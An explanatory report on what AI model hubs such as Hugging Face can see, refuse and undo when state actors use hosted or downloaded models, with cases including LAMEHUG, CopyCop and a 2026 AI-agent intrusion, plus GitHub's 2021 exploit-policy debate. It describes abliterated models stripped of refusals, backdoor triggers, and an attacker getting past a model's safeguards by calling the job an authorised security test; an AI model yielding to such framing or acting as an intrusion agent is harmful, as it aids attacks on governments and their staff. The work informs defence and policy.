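# Responsibilities of model hosting platforms when state actors use hosted models in operations

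## What is a model hub, and what can it see and control?

A model hub is a website that stores AI models that other people upload and lets visitors download them. Several of the big hubs also run models for visitors who lack the hardware. Military, intelligence and state-backed hacking groups have used both services, and people disagree about what the companies that run the hubs should do about it. Much of the disagreement is about how much these companies know about their users and which of their decisions they can later reverse.

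### Weights, copies and abliterated models

A hub mainly stores model weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until a model does its task well. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without an internet connection, and neither its maker nor the site it came from is notified when it is used. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, usually under a licence that sets some conditions. The makers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

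People can modify open-weight models as well as download them. They train a model further on their own examples, compress it to fit on a laptop, or blend it with another model. Then they upload the result as a new repository, which is a folder of files with its own page and owner. A popular model soon has many of these derivatives, most of them under accounts with no tie to the original maker. If a hub deletes the original, the derivatives stay up until someone deals with each one. A hub can find exact duplicates by comparing file fingerprints, but further training changes the numbers in the file, so the fingerprints no longer match.

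Makers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. An abliterated model is a modified copy from which somebody has removed that tendency to refuse, while leaving most of the model's abilities in place. Public hubs carry many of these derivatives, and uploaders tend to put "abliterated" in the model's name because other users search for it. A hub therefore cannot rely on the maker's safeguards once the weights are public.

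### Hugging Face and the other hubs

Most of the evidence concerns one hub, Hugging Face. It works from the United States and France, and the contracting party in its *Terms of Service* is a Delaware corporation, so US law binds it wherever its users are. The latest figures for its size come from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which agreed in September 2026 to buy it. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications on the site, and more than 18 million users, including 200,000 companies. Hugging Face's own documentation lists over 2 million models but 1.5 million datasets. An out-of-date page would explain the lower model count but hardly the higher dataset count, so the two companies probably count differently.

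Hugging Face's annualised revenue is roughly $150 million, according to *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (Estrada, 2026). A company that small cannot have staff examine 3 million models by hand, so it has to rely on automatic scans, complaints, and what uploaders write about their own models.

Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. On 4 December 2026, the parties still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). European regulators are looking at Nvidia's pledge to keep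 the site open and neutral between hardware makers. The hub's revenue is too low to trigger an EU merger review in the normal way, but ten civil society organisations have asked the European authorities to investigate (Bologa, *AI Antitrust*, 2026).

These inquiries are about competition. For state use, the sale matters mainly because it would change who decides what stays on the site. Huang says Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, so the site's owner would also make some of the models it hosts. He promised to keep supporting open models from every builder and said Nvidia could help improve safety, among other things, but did not say how.

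There are other hubs, and several of them often host the same weights. ModelScope, set up by Alibaba, is the main Chinese counterpart. GitHub, owned by Microsoft, hosts mostly source code and has argued with security researchers for years over which attack code to allow. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, with a library of models to download. Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, also stores models and datasets. Civitai specialises in models that generate images and video, and also runs them for users.

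### What the hub sees, service by service

Hugging Face offers several services under one name, and they differ a great deal in what they reveal about a user.

The simplest way to get a model from a hub is to download its files. A visitor can download a public model without an account, in which case the hub has little more than a network address, a time and the name of the file. According to *Hugging Face Privacy Policy*, an annotated copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face records network addresses, the date and location of sessions, login details and the type of device. The policy also says the company may look at users' private content without their consent for security or to meet a legal duty. A hub cannot see what a model does once it is running on someone else's computer. Hugging Face understated this limit in its 2024 comments on open-weight models to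 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, which described local use as "less monitorable" if a user breaks the terms.

Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a user who wants to download a gated model must agree to share a username and email address with the uploader, who may ask for more information. Access is granted to individuals, never to a whole organisation. The uploader decides whether to gate a model and how strictly. For organisations that gate a whole collection of models at once, Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes automatic approval as the default, so anyone who agrees to share contact details gets access. Administrators can switch to manual review, and they can reject a user at any later time. The default setting does little to restrict access, but it leaves a list of accounts. An investigator may want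 that list afterwards, though an email address proves little about the person behind it.

With hosted inference, the weights stay on the server, which runs the model on the user's prompt and returns an answer. Hugging Face offers this as a shared service on its own machines and also rents out dedicated servers, called Inference Endpoints. For Inference Endpoints, Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* says the company does not store what customers send and keeps logs for 30 days.

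Much of the traffic, though, goes to other companies. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists 17 outside firms, including Groq, Together, the French company Scaleway and the Chinese model maker Z.ai. A user sends Hugging Face a request with an access token, a string of characters tied to an account. Hugging Face forwards the request, by default to whichever provider runs that model fastest, or to another if that one is down, and relays the answer back to the user. Hugging Face states in its security notes for this service that it stores neither the request nor the response. It keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, without user data or tokens, and refers users to each provider's own policy for the rest. In "custom key" mode, users who already have an account with a provider send requests directly to that provider, bypassing Hugging Face.

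In the chat version of the routing service, the model's name is in the same message as the prompt, so the hub's server has to open the message to route it. Hugging Face could therefore inspect prompts in transit, but it has chosen not to keep any. This helps protect ordinary users' privacy, but if a security firm brings evidence of an attack two months later, Hugging Face may have no prompts to examine. On HuggingChat, the company's chat website, Hugging Face does store the conversation history so that users can return to it, and keeps it until they delete it.

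The table compares the services. The refusal column lists what the hub could technically refuse, whether or not Hugging Face does so today.

| Service | What the hub sees | What it can refuse | What it can undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Network address, time, file; an account only if the user logs in. No prompts or outputs | To host the model, or to serve a given account or network address | It can remove the model for later visitors. Copies already downloaded go on working |
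| Gated download | The same, plus username, email address and any further answers. No prompts or outputs | The uploader can turn away an applicant; the hub can remove the model or close the account | Uploader or hub can end access to the repository. Copies already downloaded go on working |
| Inference on the hub's own servers | Account, network address, time, model; prompts and outputs while the server handles them | The account, the model or, with a filter, a single prompt | It can cut off the user or shut down the model at once |
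| Routing to an outside provider | Account, network address, time, model; prompts and outputs in transit. The provider sees the prompts too | The account, the model or the provider | It can cut off the user at once, but the user may go to the provider directly |
| Direct call with the user's own provider key | No prompts or outputs; the provider has them | Little beyond listing the provider on its pages | Nothing; only the provider can cut off the user |
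| Chat website | Account, network address, time, and stored conversations until the user deletes them | The account, the model or, with a filter, a single prompt | It can cut off the user at once |

As the last column shows, a hub can end hosted access at any moment but cannot recall a download, and most of the later arguments rest on this fact. Under the enforcement terms in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), the company may disable content and close accounts, but these powers cover only what is on its own servers. Someone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them, copy them to a colleague or share them over a peer-to-peer network that no company controls. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok model over such a network in 2024. The law also works against recall. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, anyone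 who makes a repository public grants every other user permanent, irrevocable rights to use and build on it.

Hugging Face put more weight on removal in its 2024 comments, arguing that a well-run platform can attach warnings to a model, steer users to safer ones, add a gate or take the model down, "drastically reducing availability". That is plausible for people who do not yet have the model, but it does nothing about a group that already has it, and a state-backed group is more likely than most to have saved a copy.

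In the same comments, Hugging Face questioned how much safer hosted access is. It said open weights can be riskier than hosted access when the attacker needs to retrain the model in ways a hosted service would not permit, software can easily recognise the harmful requests, and the service's safeguards withstand simple evasion. On this view, hosting gives less protection than it appears to when filters are easy to fool. The company also warned that blocks are easy to get around and that false alarms shut out honest researchers. This is a fair argument about stopping misuse as it happens, but it leaves out what a host can do later. Once an outside party has identified an account as part of an attack, the host can close it even if no filter worked, and the attacker's tool stops working until its operators find another account or supplier.

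### State actors, and who can identify them

A state actor is a government body, or a group working for one, that carries out hacking, influence or military operations. Examples include an intelligence agency and a private contractor that runs fake accounts for a ministry. The term applies to allied as well as hostile states, so an allied army that plans an operation with a downloaded model is also a state actor.

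Attribution is the judgement that a particular actor was behind an operation, and investigators normally state how confident they are in it. They compare malicious code with earlier samples, trace servers, look at who the victims were, and sometimes use secret intelligence. This can take months. A hub holds only a small part of the evidence, and an operator can fake most of that part with a throwaway email address and a rented connection in another country. So a hub will usually find out from someone else, after the operation, that a user was a state actor. Refusing an organisation that signs up under its own name is much easier than spotting one that hides its identity, so a duty that is reasonable in the first case may be impossible to meet in the second.

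LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian investigators linked in 2025 to a Russian military hacking group, sent its prompts to a model through Hugging Face's hosted service. In its 2024 comments, Hugging Face had doubted that the problem was large. It wrote that open-weight models were "unnecessary for state actor threats" because states that wanted such models would probably build their own. This may well be true of the richest agencies, but a group that could manage without a free tool may still use it.

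The model in that case came from Alibaba, a Chinese company. Public debate often misses the difference between a state using a model and a state influencing the company that made it. If the concern is the user, conduct matters and the model may come from anywhere, since Russian hackers can use an American model as well as a Chinese one. The remedies are checks on accounts, records of use and the power to cut off users. If the concern is the maker, the danger is that a government has had the model trained to slant its answers, or to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Checking the identity of downloaders doesn't help here, because the user may be an innocent firm. A hub can instead label the model's origin and test its weights before anyone downloads it, although tests can miss a well-hidden trigger.

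Where a model runs also affects who can see the prompts. Running Chinese weights on an American server does not by itself send prompts to China, but sending a request to a Chinese provider gives that company the prompt. Hugging Face routes requests to the fastest provider unless the user chooses one, so users who care where their prompts go have to choose a provider themselves.

Governments may act on either worry, and the rules would affect different people. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia warned that possible government restrictions on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin are a risk to the business it is buying. A ban on Chinese-made models would remove many models from the hub, but a Russian or Chinese agency could still download everything else.

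## How have state actors used models from public hubs?

The best-documented case is LAMEHUG, malware that sent its prompts through Hugging Face. Investigators could identify the hub and the model because both names were in the malware's code. A model running on its operator's own computer leaves no such evidence, so outsiders learn about state use of downloaded weights mostly from academic papers, purchasing notices and operators' mistakes.

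### Hosted inference: the LAMEHUG case

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that someone was emailing officials in the name of a ministry representative. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the emails came from a hijacked account and carried a compressed file disguised as a document. Opening it started a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, describes the recipients as executive bodies and the target as the security and defence sector. Neither statement gives the number of infected machines.

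LAMEHUG gathered information about the infected computer's hardware, running programs and network connections. It then searched common folders for office documents and PDFs, and sent what it found to a server the attackers controlled. Many older spying tools do the same using built-in commands, but LAMEHUG carried only short descriptions of each task in plain English. It sent these through Hugging Face's service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, received Windows commands in reply and ran them without checking them.

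Google, which calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL, found it in June, some weeks before the Ukrainian alert. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as the first malware the company had seen querying a language model in a live operation. Some copies posed as an "uncensored" image generator and guided the user through making a picture while the malware requested its commands in the background.

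Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, analysed the malware samples for the network-security company Cato Networks and reported finding about 270 Hugging Face access tokens. Google thinks the attackers probably stole the tokens. If so, most of the accounts belonged to people who had no part in the attack. Nobody has explained why the malware needed so many tokens, but most likely it was so that others would still work if Hugging Face revoked one.

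The web addresses that Simonovich found in the samples point to two more companies. Requests for text went through Hugging Face to Hyperbolic, an American firm, and requests for images went to Nebius, a Dutch one. Hugging Face was therefore probably only routing requests to an outside provider that ran the model, although most accounts describe the model as hosted on the hub. Either Hyperbolic or Nebius could have stopped a request it received if it had known the request's purpose.

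Very little of this traffic would have pointed to Russia. LAMEHUG ran on the victims' computers, so its requests would normally have reached the hub from the victims' network addresses, some of them presumably inside Ukrainian ministries. The tokens probably belonged to real users. The attackers used the prompts to request an inventory of a machine and copies of its documents, which a system administrator might also want. They did not need an abliterated model, since nothing in these requests would obviously have triggered a refusal from the ordinary version of Qwen. The same few sentences arriving under many accounts might have looked odd, but only to someone comparing prompts across them.

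There is almost no public record of what Hugging Face did next. CERT-UA, Cato and Google do not report whether it revoked the tokens, warned their owners or searched its logs for other victims. In the same 2025 publication, Google lists the action it took in each case of abuse of its own model, Gemini, but lists none for PROMPTSTEAL, presumably because the accounts belonged to another company's service. The prompts are still available because they were inside the malware. Only Hugging Face and its providers could have known how often the malware queried the model and from how many places, and no such figures are public.

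CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. It did not explain why, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). Google named APT28 without qualification. Its analysts had found the malware first, so they may well have had their own evidence, but they did not publish it either. By April 2026, MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking tools, gave the attribution with no confidence level. The Russian link is likely, but outsiders cannot check it. A hub deciding what to do in July 2025 would have had to rely on one agency's unexplained judgement.

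Several analysts thought the attack was a trial. Simonovich pointed to the simple code, the open use of a well-known AI service, security that was careless for a group as skilled as APT28, the circulation of several variants, and Russia's record of testing new methods on Ukraine. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, called the operation "fairly primitive" in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*. Its human operators had scripted every step, and the model only filled in the commands. Russo's team had already built something almost identical in its laboratory.

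These are good reasons to think the tool was immature, but they don't make the attack harmless. The emails went to real officials, and the malware copied whatever documents it found. Google classed the malware as "observed in operations". Someone evidently thought the trial was worth continuing, because Google later found new samples that were better disguised and communicated with the attackers differently.

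The model gave APT28 concealment rather than skill, since the commands were standard ones that the group could have written into the program itself. Russo explained that anyone scanning the file would find no malicious instructions in it, and Simonovich noted that traffic to an AI service looks legitimate. However, the malware could collect nothing without an answer from someone else's server. Even the gain is uncertain, as iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* observed that Google had not confirmed that the commands worked reliably.

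### Downloaded weights: ChatBIT and CopyCop

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta. Six researchers had described ChatBIT in a paper that June. They came from three institutions, two of which were part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. They reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service.

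The military link is clear because the researchers printed their affiliations, but there is almost no evidence of use in operations. Llama saved them the cost of training a language model from scratch, but 100,000 dialogue records is very little data for the purpose, and Llama 2 was already dated when the story came out. Meta replied that its terms forbade such use and that the PLA had no authorisation. Days later it announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, which meant that it still objected to use by the PLA but no longer to military use in general.

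CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, comes closer to an operation. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, ties it to Russian military intelligence and to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow. In 2024 Recorded Future found signs that the network was producing articles with OpenAI's models. Some published articles still contained parts of the operators' instructions to the chatbot. Recorded Future reported that by 2025 CopyCop had moved to "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 on its own servers.

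Uncensored derivatives of Llama 3 are common on public hubs, so the operators probably got theirs from one, though anybody could have passed them a copy. Moving to a private server makes sense for a group that expects a provider to close its accounts. It also means that no provider has logs that could confirm Recorded Future's account. The model let CopyCop publish in volume, since a few people can fill hundreds of sites if software rewrites the articles, but that doesn't mean many people read them. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks how Russian, Iranian, Chinese and Saudi propagandists use Gemini, wrote in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that none of the attempts it had seen had produced "breakthrough capabilities".

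### The Chinese military's paperwork

Most of the newer evidence about downloaded weights comes from documents that the Chinese military and its researchers published. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China issued a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a series of military purchasing records that the report cites.

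| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for a military office network, adaptable to local use |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for development work on an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents, built on an internal network with no internet access |
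| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A model for a cyber range (a practice network for hackers), able to support "intelligent attack" |

A purchasing notice records what a buyer asked for but does not prove that anyone delivered or used the system. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The notices, as IANS describes them, also do not show where the weights came from. A Chinese army unit does not need an American hub to get a Chinese model, because it can use ModelScope, the maker or a contractor. The records do show that much of the demand is ordinary, and that armies like downloadable models because they can run them on a network that nobody outside can reach.

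Chinese military researchers also prefer models they can run on their own networks. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, most collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber-warfare, wanted AI help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks.

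Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation. Other papers in the review use distillation to shrink models to fit on military equipment. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could keep analysing video for navigation and targeting after losing contact with their base. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These projects are closer to battlefield use than ChatBIT was, but they are still experiments. Most of this work has little to do with model hubs, because the researchers used a closed American service or models they had shrunk themselves.

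The House report also describes a different kind of link in an annex on Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

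Officers might visit a model maker to buy its product, to get help running it, or to influence how the company trains it. Only the last would put other users of GLM at risk. The published annex does not show which purpose the officers had, and it describes no operation. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more. The committees were also arguing for a policy, since their Republican chairmen want tighter federal restrictions on Chinese models. The officers' purpose matters in practice to Hugging Face because the hub routes requests to outside companies, including Zhipu, which does business abroad as Z.ai.

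### Attacks in 2026 with an uncertain connection to hubs

News reports from 2026 often say that state hackers used DeepSeek or "open-source AI", but few say how the attackers reached the model. These reports therefore aren't necessarily evidence of hub use. The attackers could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights from a hub, used an American provider's hosted inference, or used DeepSeek's own service in China, which doesn't involve a hub.

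TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, makes the broadest claim. It reported in Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI and using it to develop malware. The firm's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). But the researchers could not always identify the model, according to OODA Loop's digest of the story. TeamT5 watches these groups closely and its count may well be right, but a rise in attacks after the groups adopted AI does not show that AI caused it. *Dark models* also describes a Chinese contractor group that worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. For years, the group ran a platform that scanned for targets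 on an industrial scale without an AI agent.

In June 2026, the security firm Hunt.io discovered a campaign with good evidence of which models the operators used but little evidence of state involvement. *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding the operators' logs and attack scripts, along with victims' source code. The operators used both DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Code, a closed product from the American company Anthropic, to help rework exploits, find ways around defences and produce phishing pages. Their targets included government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, as well as financial firms on three continents. SC Media describes the campaign as espionage by Chinese actors but does not connect them to any government body.

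Over four days in early July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents against the Taiwanese government. The agents did most of the work, and nobody has identified the model they ran on. Lee reports that Dream, the Israeli security firm that analysed the attack, found that the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attacker got past the model's safeguards by describing the job as an authorised security test. Suspicion fell on China, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed only that an AI-agent intrusion had taken place and did not say who was responsible.

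Dream could identify the two open-source agent frameworks used in that attack. An agent framework is software that lets a model use tools one after another and act on the results. It usually works with whatever model its operator connects, so identifying the framework reveals little about the model. Google's analysts faced the same limit in May 2026. They reported that a suspected Chinese group had used two open-source security tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm, but they did not name the model used with them.

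Between LAMEHUG and the Taiwan attack, models went from supplying a few commands to navigating a network on their own. Open-weight models have improved just as quickly. The House committees cite a September 2026 finding by an American AI developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself. The developer rated it about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. The committees add that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model. A state group could therefore do more with a downloaded model now than LAMEHUG did.

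### What the public record leaves out

Providers of closed models can read state hackers' prompts, and several publish what they find. Google's 2025 report describes how an Iranian state group, which Google calls TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and the script's encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the wider campaign. It would not have seen them if the group had put the same question to a downloaded model.

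In May 2026, Google's analysts described a North Korean group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to study known software flaws and test exploits for them, and a Chinese group, APT27, using Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for disguising where attacks come from. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises the September edition, which also describes a Russian group that tried out AI models in bots monitoring Telegram channels and Iranian operators who used AI to create false personas. Google can read prompts sent to Gemini but not those sent to other companies' models, so its reports don't show whether state hackers prefer Gemini.

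No company can see how downloaded weights are used. Cases come to light when a researcher publishes a paper, a purchasing office posts a notice, a propagandist forgets to delete a sentence that reveals the use of a model, or a hacker leaves a server exposed. The known cases are therefore skewed towards some states. China features heavily because its military researchers and purchasing offices publish a good deal, while Russian intelligence units publish nothing of the kind. American and allied forces that use open-weight models generally appear in the press as customers, and Western security firms have little reason to investigate them.

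We cannot tell from published cases whether state actors more often use hosted models or downloaded weights, because nobody knows what share of operations on downloaded weights becomes public. Suppose, as an invented example, that providers detect and publish one in four state operations on hosted models, while only one in a hundred operations on downloaded weights becomes public. Ten known cases of each kind would then imply 40 operations on hosted models and 1,000 on downloaded weights. If one in four operations on downloaded weights also became public, both totals would be 40.

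Information is incomplete even for closed services. The public learned of PLA Unit 96941's work with GPT-3.5 from the unit's own paper and a news agency, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' questions about the findings. Google reports that attackers now use intermediaries and automated sign-ups to access the better models anonymously, which makes it harder for providers to recognise state groups among their customers.

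Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace because the companies behind it do not report misuse. This is true of hosted services such as DeepSeek's own, whose operators could look for state hackers and publish what they found. But DeepSeek cannot monitor the use of downloaded weights, just as Meta could not monitor CopyCop's use of Llama, so more openness from Chinese companies would not reveal this kind of misuse.

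Security firms also distort the picture, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe. Cato's analysis of LAMEHUG, for example, ends with a list of Cato products. Google and CERT-UA examined the LAMEHUG samples as well, so Cato's commercial interest is no reason to doubt them. Claims that rest on one firm's private data, such as the doubling TeamT5 reported, need more care.

Trends in published cases are as hard to interpret as the totals. CopyCop apparently moved from OpenAI's service to its own servers. If other groups also move as providers get better at catching them, the number of published cases could fall while misuse grows. Hubs also have an incentive not to investigate. If Hugging Face looked for state users in its hosted traffic and published what it found, as Google does, it would appear to have a bigger problem than hubs that never looked.

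## How did GitHub decide which attack code it would host?

Little is known about how Hugging Face handled LAMEHUG, but GitHub debated a similar question in public four years earlier. In March 2021 it removed code for attacking software made by its parent company, Microsoft, while Chinese state-linked hackers were attacking the same software. Security researchers objected, and within three months GitHub had rewritten its policy. The new policy is probably the closest precedent for model hubs, though it applies to some uses of models much better than others.

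### The ProxyLogon removal

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that hackers were breaking into Exchange, its email server software, through four zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the maker has released a fix. Microsoft's *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021) attributed the attacks with high confidence to Hafnium, a group the company considered state-sponsored and based in China. Microsoft issued emergency patches. Researchers called the flaws, and the code that exploits them, ProxyLogon.

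The patches did not end the attacks. Microsoft warned in *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) that other groups had joined in and that it expected more attacks as they automated the work. According to Ars Technica coverage reposted on the security site Packet Storm (2021), Hafnium's campaign began in January. By mid-March at least ten advanced hacking groups had used the flaws, and an estimated 125,000 servers still lacked the patch.

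On 10 March, Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, published a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub that combined two of the four flaws. He posted it as a gist, a code snippet with its own page, and explained it in a blog post in Vietnamese. In Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*, Jang said he wanted to give people a last chance to patch "before everything go burning". He told BleepingComputer, in remarks relayed by Malwarebytes, that he had left errors in the code "just for trolling the reader". It did not run as posted, but three other researchers got it working with some adjustments.

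GitHub took the code down within hours. A spokesperson acknowledged that such code has educational and research value, but said GitHub had acted on reports that this example concerned "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited". Jang told Vice that the removal was "ok".

It is still unclear how far Microsoft was involved. According to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021), Microsoft's security team intervened after six hours, but The Record did not explain how it knew this. GitHub presented the decision as its own, and Microsoft declined to comment. GitHub later let Jang and others upload the code again.

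### The argument over the removal

Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, was among the first to complain. His firm was busy with calls from ProxyLogon victims, so he knew how bad the attacks were. But he was shocked that Microsoft, as he saw it, had removed a researcher's exploit code for Microsoft's own product after releasing a patch. Researchers commonly publish exploits once a patch is out. Some others in the industry added that GitHub had left up similar code for attacking other companies' products.

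Tavis Ormandy, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, compared Jang's code with Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits that both professional testers and criminals use. He conceded that sharing such tools with professionals also means sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* that a public exploit can push organisations into patching. Other analysts replied that small organisations often lack the staff to patch quickly.

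The security company Tenable argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped defenders from studying the exploit and working out how to detect it, while attackers kept sharing it in underground forums. This was overstated, since defenders could still find copies on archive sites. But an engineer at a hospital or a small council is much more likely to look on GitHub than on an obscure archive.

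Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, defended GitHub. He had seen it remove malicious code aimed at other companies' products, and he doubted that Microsoft had played any part. He thought the code broke GitHub's existing rule on active malware and exploits because it was so new and so many servers were at imminent risk of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He answered Kennedy's point about the patch by saying that more than 50,000 servers still lacked it. He called the release of a complete, ready-made attack "recklessness". Jang's code was not fully ready-made, but it needed little work.

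Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary suggested that researchers instead study an exploit privately and publish only advice on defending against it. This would have given Tenable's defenders some of what they wanted, but they would have had to trust the advice without being able to test it.

Hutchins has the stronger argument about the patch, because a patch protects only the servers whose owners have installed it. But removing the code could have done very little to stop state hackers. Hafnium had been using the flaws for about two months before Jang published anything, and several other groups also had working exploits. A skilled team could also find the flaw by comparing the Exchange software before and after the patch. Malwarebytes noted that the security firm Praetorian had published its method for doing this. GitHub might have slowed down only less capable criminals. Doing so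 for a week or two could have been worthwhile. Researchers have studied exploit publication more generally, but nobody measured whether the removal worked in this case.

### From the April draft to the June policy

GitHub's rules at the time banned "any active malware or exploits". Read literally, this covered Metasploit and many other projects that GitHub had hosted for years. Hutchins was probably right that Jang's code broke the rule too, but removing it while leaving the others up looked arbitrary.

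On 29 April 2021, GitHub's chief security officer proposed distinguishing "actively harmful content", which GitHub would ban, from "at-rest code" for research, which it would welcome (Hanley, 2021, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*). The draft banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". It also let GitHub restrict research code that "still poses a risk" if GitHub was receiving abuse reports and maintainers were working on a fix. Anyone could comment until 1 June.

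Most commenters disliked the draft, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates*. Jason Lang of TrustedSec objected to GitHub policing what counts as harm, since one person might apply the word to a single exploit and another to all of Metasploit. Robert Graham of Errata Security pointed out that hackers had already set up their attacks to download his code automatically, so he would be breaking the new rule because of what strangers did.

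Commenters raised other objections in the public discussion thread that vollmera (2021) opened for GitHub. One asked what an "active attack" was, given that viruses from the 1990s still infect old industrial machines. Another cited mimikatz, a tool for extracting Windows passwords that attackers use every day but that has also helped defenders find weaknesses. A third predicted that state-backed groups would deliberately use a public tool to get GitHub to remove it, while keeping their own private versions. There is no sign that anyone has tried this, but any rule that removes a tool because attackers use it gives attackers some control over which tools defenders can find.

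Some commenters offered alternatives. One suggested allowing only a basic exploit, not a ready-to-run version, for the first 30 days after a patch. Another wanted GitHub to slow automated downloads of code that malware was fetching, or to require a login for it. Malware usually fetches files without an account, so a login requirement could interrupt an attack while still letting any researcher read the code.

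Hanley replied in the thread that the old wording had been too broad and that the draft had not made it clearer. He wrote that GitHub did not want to "adjudicate intent" or dictate how researchers disclose flaws. His example of a violation was a repository created to deliver malware into a specific victim's systems. GitHub revised the text on 3 May and 20 May. Several critics then said they were satisfied, and the new policy took effect on 4 June.

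GitHub set out the resulting policy in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). It now explicitly permits dual-use security tools and research and assumes that their authors mean well. It forbids using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm", and limits such harms to exhausted resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. Users can appeal against any restriction on their content or account.

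GitHub's current rule bans direct support for an attack, such as delivering malicious programs or managing the servers that control infected computers. The ban applies where there was "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring", so a tool that someone wrote for research does not become forbidden because a criminal later uses it.

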